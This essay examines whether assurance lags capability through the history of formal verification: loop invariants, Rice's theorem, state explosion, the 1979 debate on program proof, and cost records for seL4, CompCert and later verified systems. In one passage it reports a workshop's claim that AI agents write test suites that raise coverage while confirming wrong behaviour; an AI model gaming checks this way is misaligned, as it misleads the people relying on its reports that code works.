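# Does Assurance Lag Capability? Evidence from the History of Formal Verification

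## What it would mean for assurance to lag capability

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that software or hardware meets a written specification, with a computer checking the proof. Its ideas date from the late 1960s, and researchers and engineers have since applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels, distributed systems and cryptographic code, but most software runs without it. The field's history is now relevant to whether anyone can check what AI produces as fast as AI produces it.

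Many people who write about AI think assurance is not keeping pace with capability. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) sets out a research programme for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. Ammann writes that AI agents now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, while the ability to verify that software "has not kept pace". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a similar idea with two cost curves. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time, so the gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check keeps growing.

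That conclusion depends heavily on who or what does the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that letting AI check AI creates false confidence, since the two systems may share blind spots. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts or rejects each step of an argument by fixed rules, without using judgement. If proof can replace much of the human checking, human time limits less of the work.

Capability is what builders can make and put into use, whether or not anyone has checked it. Assurance is confidence that a system does what it should, justified by evidence that others can examine. A programmer's hunch that the code is fine is not assurance, even when the hunch is right.

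Formal verification is a good place to test the claim because it leaves unusually clear records, clearer than those of code review. A checker either accepts or rejects a proof, so we can tell when the proof was completed and exactly which code it covers. Proof is also the remedy that many people worried about a lag favour. Ammann's programme aims to make it faster and cheaper with AI, and *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of computer scientists, recommends AI models that generate proofs along with code. The test is biased, however, because proof is about the most demanding form of assurance, so a lag in proof would not establish a lag in weaker kinds of checking.

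The claim is also made about both software that AI writes and AI systems themselves. Ammann's example is AI-written software, which is ordinary code to which ordinary methods of proof apply. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, describes a widening "verification asymmetry" for the AI systems themselves. Taylor, who runs a company that develops AI with trustworthy outputs, makes an exception for mathematics, where anyone can download a machine-checkable proof and confirm it in minutes.

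### A small program and its proof

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the specification requires that the list contain at least one number. It also requires that the result be at least as large as every number in the list, and that the result be one of those numbers. Both conditions on the result are necessary, because a function that always returned the biggest integer the machine can store would satisfy the first, and a function that returned whatever came first in the list would satisfy the second.

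The implementation is the code that finds the answer:

```
largest(a):
    m = a[0]
    i = 1
    while i < length(a):
        if a[i] > m:
            m = a[i]
        i = i + 1
    return m
```

A test runs this code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Given 3, 7, 2 it should return 7, and it does. A proof covers every list. The loop makes this difficult because it may run any number of times. The standard way to handle it is with a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and that each iteration preserves. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, work through this function and twenty other algorithms. A suitable invariant here is that m is the largest of the first i numbers and that i does not exceed the length of the list. The proof then runs as follows.

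1. Before the loop, i is 1 and m is the first number, so m is the largest of the first one. The list has at least one number, so i is within the length.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and the loop takes another turn. If the next number is greater than m, it is greater than all the earlier ones too, and m takes its value. If it is not greater, m stays as it was. Either way m is now the largest of the first i + 1 numbers, and adding 1 to i restores the invariant. The turn happened only because i was less than the length, so i still does not exceed it.
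3. The loop stops when i is no longer less than the length. Since i does not exceed the length either, the two are equal, and the invariant now amounts to the specification: m is the largest number in the whole list.
4. The loop does stop, because the length minus i shrinks by 1 each turn and cannot fall below zero.

The programmer could easily have started with m = 0 and i = 0 by mistake. Every test on lists of positive numbers would still pass, but for the list −5, −2 the function would return 0, which is not in the list. A tester might not think to try negative numbers, but the proof would still fail at step 1, because nothing guarantees that 0 is in the list.

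High test coverage does not rule out undetected errors. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2010), an account of verifying an operating-system kernel, gives a fragment of C that divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Together, a test with x = 4 and y = 2 and a test with x = 8 and y = 16 execute every line and take every branch. The code still divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1, or when x is −1 and y is 0.

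The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known statement of this point in *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, where he argued that testing can show that bugs are present but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". That is slightly too strong. A newsletter essay, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that if a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them does prove it correct. A function of a single 8-bit number needs only 256 tests. But a list of ten 32-bit integers can take 2<sup>320</sup> different values, or about 10<sup>96</sup>, which is far too many to test.

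A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes to be right but does not check. The proof above assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully, that the processor compares numbers correctly, and that no caller passes an empty list. The specification can also be wrong, in which case the proof establishes the wrong thing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a study of security software that AI agents wrote and proved, argues that once verified code is easy to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying it correctly and reviewing the specification against the published standard. The argument from human time therefore still partly holds, because although a machine can check the four steps, a person has to decide whether "largest number in the list" was the right thing to ask for.

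### The tools

Tools differ in how much of the proof a person has to write. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, people write the proof with some automated help and the program checks it. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, reserves the term "proof assistant" for tools that produce proofs a small core program, the kernel, can check. Users then have to trust the kernel, but not the much larger machinery that helped to find the proof. Proof assistants can handle a very wide range of properties, but they require a lot of human effort.

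An automated verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, feels more like a programming language. The programmer writes the specification and the invariants next to the code, the tool turns all of it into logical formulas, and a solver tries to prove them. A Dafny version of the function above needs seven annotations for about six lines of working code: one condition on the input, two on the output, three clauses of invariant and a measure showing that the loop ends. The programmer doesn't have to spell out steps 1 to 4, but does have to supply the invariant, including the routine part about i not exceeding the length. De Moura (2026), who created the competing tool Lean, complains in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that solver-based proofs often break when the solver is updated, or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning.

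Model checking starts from a finite model of a system, often a protocol or a circuit, and automatically explores every state that the model can reach, looking for one that violates a stated property. When it finds one, it can output the sequence of steps that led there. Static analysis examines code without running it and looks for particular kinds of fault, such as division by zero or reading past the end of a list. Furia and colleagues observe that model checking and abstract interpretation, the theory behind much static analysis, work on programs as they are, with little extra annotation. In exchange they target specific errors. They do not usually establish functional correctness, the property that an implementation always behaves as its specification requires. A static analyser might well confirm that `largest` never reads outside the list, and have nothing to offer on whether the answer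 is the largest number. (No tool can settle every such question for every program, for reasons that computability theory makes precise.)

So "verified" can mean quite different things, and any measurement of a lag has to name the property that somebody verified.

### Four versions of the claim

"Assurance lags capability" could mean any of four things that one can measure.

1. The cost version: checking takes more labour than building. The measure is the effort ratio, which is the labour spent on verifying a system divided by the labour spent on designing and building it. The claim holds if the ratio is above 1.
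2. The delay version: proof arrives after use begins. The measure is the verification delay, the time from a system or feature becoming usable to the completion of its proof. "Usable" here means available to users, as opposed to running on the builder's own machine.
3. The coverage version: people use more than anyone has verified. The measure is the coverage gap, the difference between what is in use and what has a proof, either in size or as a share.
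4. The widening version: the gap grows over time, on whichever measure one picks.

People often run these together, but they can come apart. The following cases and their numbers are invented.

| Case | Person-years to build | Person-years to verify | Effort ratio | Verification delay | Unverified share of code in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controller; release waits for the proof | 2 | 20 | 10 | None | 0% |
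| Software library; proof comes three years after release | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 years | 100%, then 0% |
| Bank; only the login code has a proof, complete at release | 4 (login code) | 2 (login code) | 0.5 | None (login code) | 99% |

Checking the flight controller took ten times as much labour as building it, yet nobody ever flew with an unproved version. When a product can't be used until it has been proved, a high ratio of checking to building effort makes the product late instead of leaving it unchecked. An observer who looked only at the delay between use and proof would see no problem.

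The library's proof, by contrast, took little effort and came late because nobody started on it until the library was popular. Dijkstra thought this order of work was a mistake. He believed program and proof should grow "hand in hand", since a proof that comes afterwards only adds to the programmer's burden. A positive delay may therefore reflect how people organise their work more than the nature of proof. The bank's figures for its login code are excellent, but they don't cover the other 99% of its code.

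The claim that the gap is widening needs the most care, because the answer can change with the measure. Suppose the bank has 1 million lines of code in use, 10,000 of them verified, and five years later has 10 million in use, 500,000 of them verified. The unverified share has fallen from 99% to 95%, while the unverified amount has risen from 990,000 lines to 9.5 million. The share is useful for tracking the spread of good practice, but someone worried about an attacker who needs only one flaw would look at the amount.

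Effort ratios can mislead in a similar way. If AI cuts the labour of building a program from 10 person-months to 1, and the labour of proving it correct from 20 to 4, the ratio of proof effort to building effort doubles from 2 to 4. By that measure, assurance has fallen further behind. But a verified program now takes 5 person-months in total instead of 30, and a firm that could not afford one before might now buy it.

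Recent statements about AI mostly claim that the gap is widening, but not all of them specify a measure. Catalini and colleagues derive their gap from the difference between two costs. Burns and colleagues describe a "critical assurance gap" in which the volume of generated code exceeds what reviewers and validation tools can handle, which is a growing coverage gap. Ammann's phrase about keeping pace could refer to the amount, the share or the delay. Ammann also makes a separate claim that proof effort has scaled poorly with the size of systems, which concerns size rather than time. De Moura holds both that the gap is widening and that AI is making proof cheap enough to close it. Both can be true, as the example of falling labour costs shows.

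### What to compare proof with

An effort ratio can overstate how much work proof adds, because projects that forgo proof usually rely on testing and code review, which also take effort. Imagine a program that takes 10 person-years to design and write, 10 to test and review, and 30 to prove. The effort ratio is 3. But if the proof replaced all the testing and review, the project would take 40 person-years with proof and 20 without, so proof would double the total effort rather than quadruple it. The ratio also depends on what counts as building the program. If testing and review were included, the same work would give a ratio of 1.5. In practice, proof seldom replaces all testing, if only because the trusted base still needs to be tested.

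Proof can catch bugs that testing misses. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, compares the cost of proof with the expected cost of bugs to explain why industry so rarely uses proof. In the example, proof costs an extra 20 person-years, so it pays only if the bugs that testing would have missed cost more than that. They probably would not for a phone game, but they might for a pacemaker.

Other forms of assurance are also slow. De Moura notes that testing and qualifying code for new AI hardware takes months, and that certification for aircraft, cars and medical devices takes years. Testing and review may also be getting less reliable. According to Burns and colleagues, people who review very large AI-generated changes tire and miss subtler faults, and AI agents can write large test suites that raise coverage while confirming wrong behaviour. These claims are judgements from a workshop, not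 measurements. If they are right, the case for proof could get stronger even if its effort ratio stays the same.

Published cases are also mostly successes, because teams rarely write papers about projects they abandon. The survey by Ringer and colleagues chose domains in which proof had been especially influential, and it introduces one compiler as a "success story". Published effort ratios therefore probably look better than those of a typical attempt. The bias is even greater for delays, because a proof that is never finished has no delay to include in the average. If ten teams set out to prove systems already in use, four finish after a year and six give up, the literature will show a delay of one year. Teams also tend to choose systems that suit proof, meaning small and stable ones with a clear specification. On the other hand, the first project of its kind often has to build tools and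 libraries that later projects reuse, so its effort overstates what a repeat would take. The published cases alone cannot settle which of these effects is larger.

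## Theory of which parts of checking are hard

If checking programs were inherently harder than building them, assurance would have to lag capability no matter what tools people invented. The theory of computation has strong results on how hard programs are to check, but they apply to some parts of the work far more than to others. Verifying existing code involves three tasks: writing the specification, finding the proof and checking the proof.

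Checking the proof is easy. A computer goes through it step by step, in a time that grows roughly with the proof's length. In a 1979 letter to Communications of the ACM, published in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, W. D. Maurer estimated that a machine running a million instructions a second could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, in under two hours. A current processor runs billions of instructions a second, so on the same assumptions it would need a few seconds.

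Finding the proof can be extremely hard, and no algorithm can do it for every correct program. Writing the specification is also hard, because nothing formal exists to check it against. As Maurer put it, "we have no way of proving what users want". He expected the bugs in verified programs to resemble the behaviour of staff who work to rule. For example, a program might post a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it. Another correspondent, Richard Hill, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations whose staff spent 48% of their hours maintaining and enhancing programs. Of that time, 40% went on enhancements for users and only 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Proof against a specification could have saved some of the time spent on fixes and debugging, but not the time spent on users' new requests.

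### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. Pressler's *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a program H could decide this. Then someone could write a program G that takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. If H returns yes, G loops forever, and if H returns no, G halts. When G is given its own text, it halts exactly when H returns that it does not, so H is wrong about G.

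Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. If such a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it. Pressler's example is the property of always returning the square of the input. The proof shows that a tool for deciding this property would also solve the halting problem.

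1. Suppose a tool S can tell, for any program, whether it always returns the square of its input.
2. Take any program M and any input x. Write a new program Q that accepts a number n, runs M on x, throws the result away and then returns n<sup>2</sup>.
3. If M halts on x, then Q returns n<sup>2</sup> for every n and has the property. If M runs forever on x, then Q never returns anything and lacks the property.
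4. Running S on Q therefore reveals whether M halts on x. No algorithm can do that for every M and x, so S cannot exist.

For another property, replace "returns n<sup>2</sup>" with the behaviour of some program that has it. (If a program that never returns anything also has the property, run the argument on the opposite property.)

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that gives a correct yes or no for every program. Programmers don't need such a tool, because they choose which program to write, usually have some idea why it should work, and can rewrite it if the proof gets awkward. Columbia University's *Lecture 0* lists three desirable properties of a verification method: a clean report means no bugs, a reported failure means a real bug, and the method always finishes. By Rice's theorem, no method can have all three for all programs. Most tools give up the guarantee that every reported failure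 is real, so they reject some correct programs, and the programmer then has to supply a hint or change the code. According to the lecture notes, such systems can still prove "virtually every program we would care about".

Someone who receives a finished program with no explanation of why it works is in a situation closer to the theorem's. That includes a team verifying old code whose programmers have left, and anyone trying to prove AI-generated code correct when it came without a proof.

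Small programs can also be intractable. In 2016 Stefan O'Rear, improving on work by Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson, constructed a Turing machine with 1,919 states that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. Pressler compares its size to a Python program of 100 to 200 lines. However, making a program this hard to verify took deliberate design, and practical work rarely calls for one.

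### Finding a proof and checking one

In complexity theory, which studies how much work problems take, the class NP contains yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Each "yes" answer has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for the true-or-false variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. For a formula with 300 variables, a certificate is a list of 300 values that a computer can check by substituting them in. Without the list, the obvious method is to try up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. Good solvers usually do far better, but computer scientists generally believe that no method is quick on every formula.

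Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n steps is also an NP problem, and the proof is the certificate. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how fast a machine could solve this problem. Pressler describes the letter as the first appearance of the P versus NP problem.

Maurer's letter gives a good example from program verification. A colleague, also an expert, could not see how to prove that an eleven-line sorting program halts. The program compares two neighbouring numbers in a list of 100. If they are in order, it moves forward one place, and if not, it swaps them and moves back one, so its position I goes up and down. As with `largest`, the proof needs a whole number that decreases on every pass through the loop but never goes below zero. On the drive home, Maurer thought of 2U − I + 99, where U is the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are out of order.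 Proving that this number decreases on every pass requires checking only three cases.

- With no swap, U stays the same and I rises by 1, so the total falls by 1.
- With a swap and a step back, U and I both fall by 1, so the total falls by 1.
- With a swap at the start of the list, where the program cannot step back, U falls by 1 and I rises by 1, so the total falls by 3.

The formula had eluded a specialist, but anyone who remembers school algebra can check it.

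Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, explains why checking a proof is also easier than reading code. Each line of a proof depends in principle on at most two earlier lines, which it cites, while the correctness of a line of code can depend on every other line in the system.

So once a proof exists, checking it is easier than finding it, and whoever finds it can pass it on. A buyer could then check in minutes a proof that took the seller years to find. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a method based on this idea, which aims to produce a justification of correctness that others can validate easily and independently.

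However, a short proof may not exist. A bug in a circuit with 300 input bits has a short certificate, the input that triggers it. The absence of bugs is a claim about all 2<sup>300</sup> inputs, and theorists expect that some true claims of this kind, including some about neural networks, have no short proof in any system. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) notes the more general result that, in any given logical system, the size of a statement puts no upper bound on the size of its shortest proof. Proofs in practice seem to grow less than this result allows. In seL4, their length has grown roughly as the square of the size of the statement.

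### State explosion

In its simplest form, model checking searches through every state the system can reach instead of looking for a clever proof. Pressler shows that in the worst case no method is much faster, because no general method can determine what a program will do in a given number of steps faster than by running it. The number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system. A system with n independent bits has 2<sup>n</sup> states. The table assumes a computer that checks a billion states per second.

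| Independent bits | States | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 37 years |
| 90 | 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 39 billion years |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10<sup>90</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>73</sup> years |

Three hundred bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms (about 10<sup>80</sup>). Faster computers hardly help, since doubling the speed lets them exhaustively check only one more bit in the same time.

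Symbolic methods avoid enumeration by describing many states at once. Imagine 300 switches, all off, and a machine that flips any two of them at each step. The number of switches that are on is always even, because each step changes it by 2, 0 or −2. This argument covers all of the roughly 10<sup>90</sup> states the machine can reach without listing them. A symbolic model checker automates this kind of reasoning by storing a formula or diagram that represents a whole set of states. One common type of diagram needs only about 600 nodes to represent "an even number of the 300 switches are on". Chip designers have used such methods heavily. The methods fail when the set has no compact description. For example, the same type of diagram grows exponentially with the number of digits when it represents the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers.

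Modular proof instead divides the system into parts and proves that each part meets its own specification. Once `largest` is proved, a program that calls it can rely on getting the largest number without anyone checking the loop again. If a 300-bit system splits into 30 modules of 10 bits that barely interact, a computer can check each module's 1,024 states separately, for a total of 30,720. Maurer similarly noted that a main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs.

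Verifying a system part by part works badly when the parts share data or depend on each other's timing, because describing their interactions can become as complicated as describing the whole system. Maurer conceded that proof techniques were shaky where a subroutine could alter its caller's variables. Pressler is more pessimistic, writing in a comment on Lipton's *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) that the hardness results go beyond the worst case and are "bad news for verification through composition".

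According to the essay *People Don't Write Programs*, some programs are fairly easy to prove correct but virtually impossible to model-check, some are the reverse, and for others neither approach works.

### The 1979 case against program proof

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), the best-known attack on formal verification, argued that program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would have good reason to believe the proofs. In the paper's account, trust in a theorem comes mainly from what people do with a proof after it is written. Mathematicians explain it to colleagues, referee it, rework it and use it in other results, and they find the mistakes along the way. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

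De Millo and colleagues thought proofs of programs could never go through this process. The proof of even a tiny program could fill dozens of pages with routine steps that no one would want to read, so no community of readers would form. They accepted that people could prove textbook algorithms correct, but denied that such proofs could be combined into a proof of a production system. An algorithm has a short specification that may last for centuries, while the specification of a real system is often about as big as the system and can change daily. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. And since changing one line can break a program, they saw no reason to think the new version would be easier to verify than the old one.

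Most of the readers whose letters the magazine printed in response were delighted, but Maurer was not. Maurer replied that people trust compilers even though nobody reads the machine code they produce. Maurer also argued that changing one part of a program leaves the proofs of untouched subroutines valid, so the repair to the proof should be only somewhat bigger than the change to the program. Maurer conceded that proving programs was very costly, saying it had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive", and offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000. De Millo and colleagues answered that Maurer had enjoyed puzzling over the sorting program because it was short and interesting, and would not do the same for a report writer in an accounts package. They added that there was no objective evidence that proof worked any better than ad hoc testing.

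Machine checking has since answered the part of the argument about length and dullness, because software can check every step of a long, tedious proof. Asperti and colleagues also point out that a checked proof can build on earlier theorems instead of starting from first principles, which De Millo and colleagues had said would take an inconceivable number of steps. By 2009 researchers had machine-checked several major theorems in proofs of 30,000 to 75,000 lines. One was the four-colour theorem, which had served in 1979 as an example of how proofs go wrong.

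Machine checking did not answer the complaint about specifications. In 2019, Lipton looked back on the paper with mixed feelings but still asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" Machine checking also did not remove the need for a trusted base, a point the philosopher James Fetzer pressed in 1988. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) summarises him as doubting that a proof about a model of a program can yield knowledge of how the implementation will behave. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) accepts that proofs rest on such assumptions and argues that engineers must deal with each one, though not necessarily by proof.

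In 2026 AI reopened the question of whether verification can be fully automated, which De Millo and colleagues had ruled out. Aktagon Signals' *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, a machine-written summary of a blog post, concludes that their objection to automation is quickly becoming weaker. Its example is Igor Konnov's AI-assisted proof in Lean that the Ben-Or protocol, which lets computers agree on a value even if some of them fail, is safe. It gives more weight to the objections that specifications are hard to get right and that reliability takes much more than proof.

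Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, sees a similar shift among users of the specification language TLA<sup>+</sup>. Model checking used to give them perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof for 20% of the effort. Helwer thinks this trade-off may no longer hold after the advances in automated theorem proving in the summer of 2026. The percentages are a rule of thumb. If proofs are becoming easier to find this quickly, specifications will take up a growing share of the remaining work.

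### Hoare's question

In 1996 Hoare, one of the founders of program proof, asked why unreliability had not severely limited the size of software, as it had seemed reasonable to predict in the 1970s. Professionally written programs still reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines. Yet telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines, with thousands of updates a year, and had become more reliable. Hoare also cited an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers, in which only ten or so were explained by software errors.

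Part of the answer was ordinary engineering discipline, including design reviews and tests severe enough to expose bad working methods as well as bad code. Programmers also over-engineered their systems. In some, they added routines that looked for implausible data and reset it to safe values, which extended the average time between crashes from hours to months.

Hoare's most interesting suggestion was that people use programs in very repetitive ways, so the errors that matter tend to show up early and get fixed. The remaining errors may be numerous but almost never cause trouble. Suppose users report 100 new errors a year, each so obscure that it would recur only once in 5,000 years. By Hoare's crude extrapolation, the system then contains about half a million such errors. Fixing every one that turned up would take a thousand years to cut the error rate by 20%, so it makes sense to leave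 them alone.

This reasoning assumes that nobody is looking for the obscure errors, but attackers are, and they can trigger one on purpose as often as they need. It also works better for developers than for users, who, as *Prediction* points out, suffer much of the harm from bugs. Still, the record up to 1996 is evidence against inferring disaster from a coverage gap. The amount of unproved software grew enormously without the predicted collapse, because most of its reliability came from other kinds of assurance. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, observed that systems had again become far larger and that Hoare's question could still be asked.

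Hoare still thought research on proof had been useful. It had given programmers structured programming, strict type checking and ways of hiding one module's data from another, which all made errors less likely even in code that nobody proved.

### Why theory fixes no effort ratio

Rice's theorem and the complexity results cannot determine how much effort checking takes relative to building, because they don't cover how much work building takes. They concern the hardest possible programs, whereas people mostly write programs they hope to understand.

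The limits also apply to the people who write programs. Pressler argues that they hold for human minds as much as for machines, since no one has ever observed a person exceeding them. If so, a programmer who knows that a program is correct has already done some of the work of proving it, and has probably recorded that work in the program's design. Writing a program that only seems to work takes much less effort.

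Developers therefore have some choice in how they divide the labour between building and proving. Asperti and colleagues describe program extraction, a technique first used in the Nuprl system. The user proves that every input has a suitable output, using a method that shows how to construct that output, and the system then extracts a working program from the proof. Building and proving are then the same labour, and the effort ratio has no clear meaning. At the other extreme, a team might inherit a million lines of undocumented code and have to work out why any of it works, which takes many times the effort of writing it. Both cases are consistent with every theorem above, so the only way to find out how much effort verification takes in practice is to look at how much past projects have required.

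## What verified software cost compared with building it

seL4 has the fullest cost record of any verified program. It is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel cut down to the few functions that need unrestricted control of the hardware. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished proving its functional correctness in July 2009. The ratio of proof effort to coding effort can be calculated directly for seL4, unlike for most of the other projects below, which published one labour total for both.

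### seL4

In 2009 the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines but not the assembly or the kernel's startup code.

The developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a high-level programming language, and then rewrote it by hand in C for speed. A translator turned the prototype into Isabelle definitions, which served as a detailed design. A more abstract specification of 4,900 lines states what each call to the kernel must do but not how. One large proof shows that the design does only what the specification allows, and another shows that the C code does only what the design allows.

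*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took 20.5. The Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing, took about 2 person-years, and the C took two months. Of the proof effort, 9 person-years went on general tools and libraries, half a year on writing the specifications, 8 on linking the abstract specification to the design, and 3 on linking the design to the C.

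About 80% of the work on the first link went into invariants, such as the requirement that every back pointer in a list leads to the right item. *seL4*, the original account, reports more than 150 of them. Invariants about shared data took a lot of work because the team had to show that no code in the kernel breaks them. The link to the C took less work because the Haskell was deliberately low-level, so most of the hard reasoning was done before the team turned to the C.

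The effort ratio depends on which labour goes on each side of the division.

| Proof effort | Person-years | Ratio to seL4's actual 2.2 | Ratio to an estimated 4 | Ratio to Pistachio's 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including tools | 20.5 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Work specific to seL4 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Forecast for a new, similar kernel | 6 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The last two columns are there because 2.2 person-years is low for a kernel. SLOCCount, a program that estimates labour from line counts, gives an estimate of 4 person-years for seL4. A team in Karlsruhe spent about 6 on Pistachio, a comparable microkernel with no proof. Klein and colleagues conclude that the Haskell prototype saved labour, and they recommend the method even to teams with no interest in verification. If they are right, preparing for proof reduced the labour needed to build the kernel, which makes the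 effort ratio look worse.

For a team that already has the tools, 5.2 is the best measured figure. The 6 person-years for a repeat is a forecast, though a plausible one, since the people who made it had done the work the first time and knew where the effort had gone.

Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives another figure for seL4, about 25 person-years for the verification, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. Trustworthy Systems gives 25 person-years for design, implementation and verification combined. Toby (2015), a seL4 team member writing on the project's mailing list, recommends the 2014 article as the authoritative source. Toby was explaining how a magazine article had come to claim that a verified system costs 25 times as much as one with no verification, testing or quality assurance. Someone probably divided 25 person-years by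 the single year that a simple teaching kernel might take.

Published figures for the size of the proof are similarly confusing. The usual figure of 200,000 lines includes proofs that software generated. People wrote about 165,000 of those lines. Ringer and colleagues give 480,000 lines for the initial proofs, but that is the total Klein and colleagues reported in 2014, after years of additions to the proofs.

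### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and others, mainly at the French research institute Inria, wrote and proved correct in Coq. Its main theorem is that if CompCert compiles a program that avoids undefined operations, such as reading outside an array, the resulting assembly code behaves as the source prescribes.

Published labour figures for CompCert range from 2 to 6 person-years because they describe the compiler at different stages. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) reports 2 person-years and 37,000 lines of Coq for the half of the compiler that produces machine-level code. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) adds the half that reads C and reports 3 person-years and 42,000 lines for the complete chain. The totals had reached 4 person-years and 50,000 lines in *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011), and 6 person-years and 100,000 lines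 for the larger compiler described in *Trust in compilers, code generators, and software verification tools* (Leroy, 2018).

None of these totals separates building from proving, because the team wrote the compiler in Coq. In the 42,000-line version, 14% of the lines are the compiler's algorithms, 10% define the languages, and 76% are the correctness proof. If labour were proportional to line count, verification would have taken about six times as much labour as building. That is a guess at best, since a line of proof and a line of compiler code may not take equally long to write.

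The team also avoided some proofs altogether. A compiler has to decide which values to keep in the processor's few registers, and good methods for doing so are hard to prove correct. CompCert uses an unproved method and then runs a small proved checker on each answer. The checker confirms, among other things, that two values needed at the same time never share a register. If the check fails, compilation stops, so a bug in the unproved method can prevent compilation but can't produce wrong code. The team therefore had to prove only the checker.

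### Later systems

CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale, was verified with several processors running kernel code at once, a case the seL4 proof avoided. Its multiprocessor version has 6,500 lines of C and assembly. The earlier single-processor kernel took about 2 person-years, and extending it to multiple processors took about 2 more, half of which went on a framework for reasoning about concurrency.

In *Ironclad Apps*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues used automated verification on a complete stack, from a small operating system up to four applications. A user who sends data to a remote machine running one of these applications knows that every instruction there obeys the application's specification. In their next project, IronFleet, the researchers proved both safety (the system never gives a wrong result) and liveness (it eventually gives a result) for distributed systems. The wider project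 produced over 70,000 lines of code and proof, according to the talk *Ironclad*.

The British firm Praxis built Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room, as a demonstration for the US National Security Agency. Its developers proved that the program had no run-time errors and met some key security properties, but did not attempt to prove full functional correctness. FSCQ is a file system from MIT with a proof that it recovers correctly from a crash. EverCrypt is a cryptographic library whose proofs cover correctness, memory safety and resistance to some timing attacks.

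The table gives rounded figures. Labour covers code and proof together, and a dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| System | Property proved | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | Person-years per 1,000 lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeneer (2006) | No run-time errors, some security properties | 10,000 | – | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| seL4 (2009) | Functional correctness of the C | 8,700 | 165,000 | 22.7 (13.7 without tools) | 2.6 (1.6) |
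| CompCert (2009) | Compiled code behaves as the source does | 5,900 | 32,000 | 3 | 0.5 |
| CompCert (2018) | The same, for more of C and more processors | 15,000 | 71,000 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Ironclad Apps (2014) | Whole stack obeys its specification | 7,000 | 33,000 | About 3 | 0.4 |
| IronFleet (2015) | Safety and liveness of two distributed systems | 5,100 | 39,000 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| FSCQ (2015) | Correct behaviour, including after crashes | – | 31,000, including code | Several people for 1.5 years | – |
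| CertiKOS (2016) | Functional correctness on several processors | 6,500 | 95,000 | 4 | 0.6 |
| EverCrypt (2020) | Correctness, memory safety, some timing security | About 40,000, generated | Over 100,000, including source | – | – |
| Rust system A (2025) | – | 500 | 5,000 | – | – |
| Rust system B (2025) | – | 4,600 | 11,000 | – | – |

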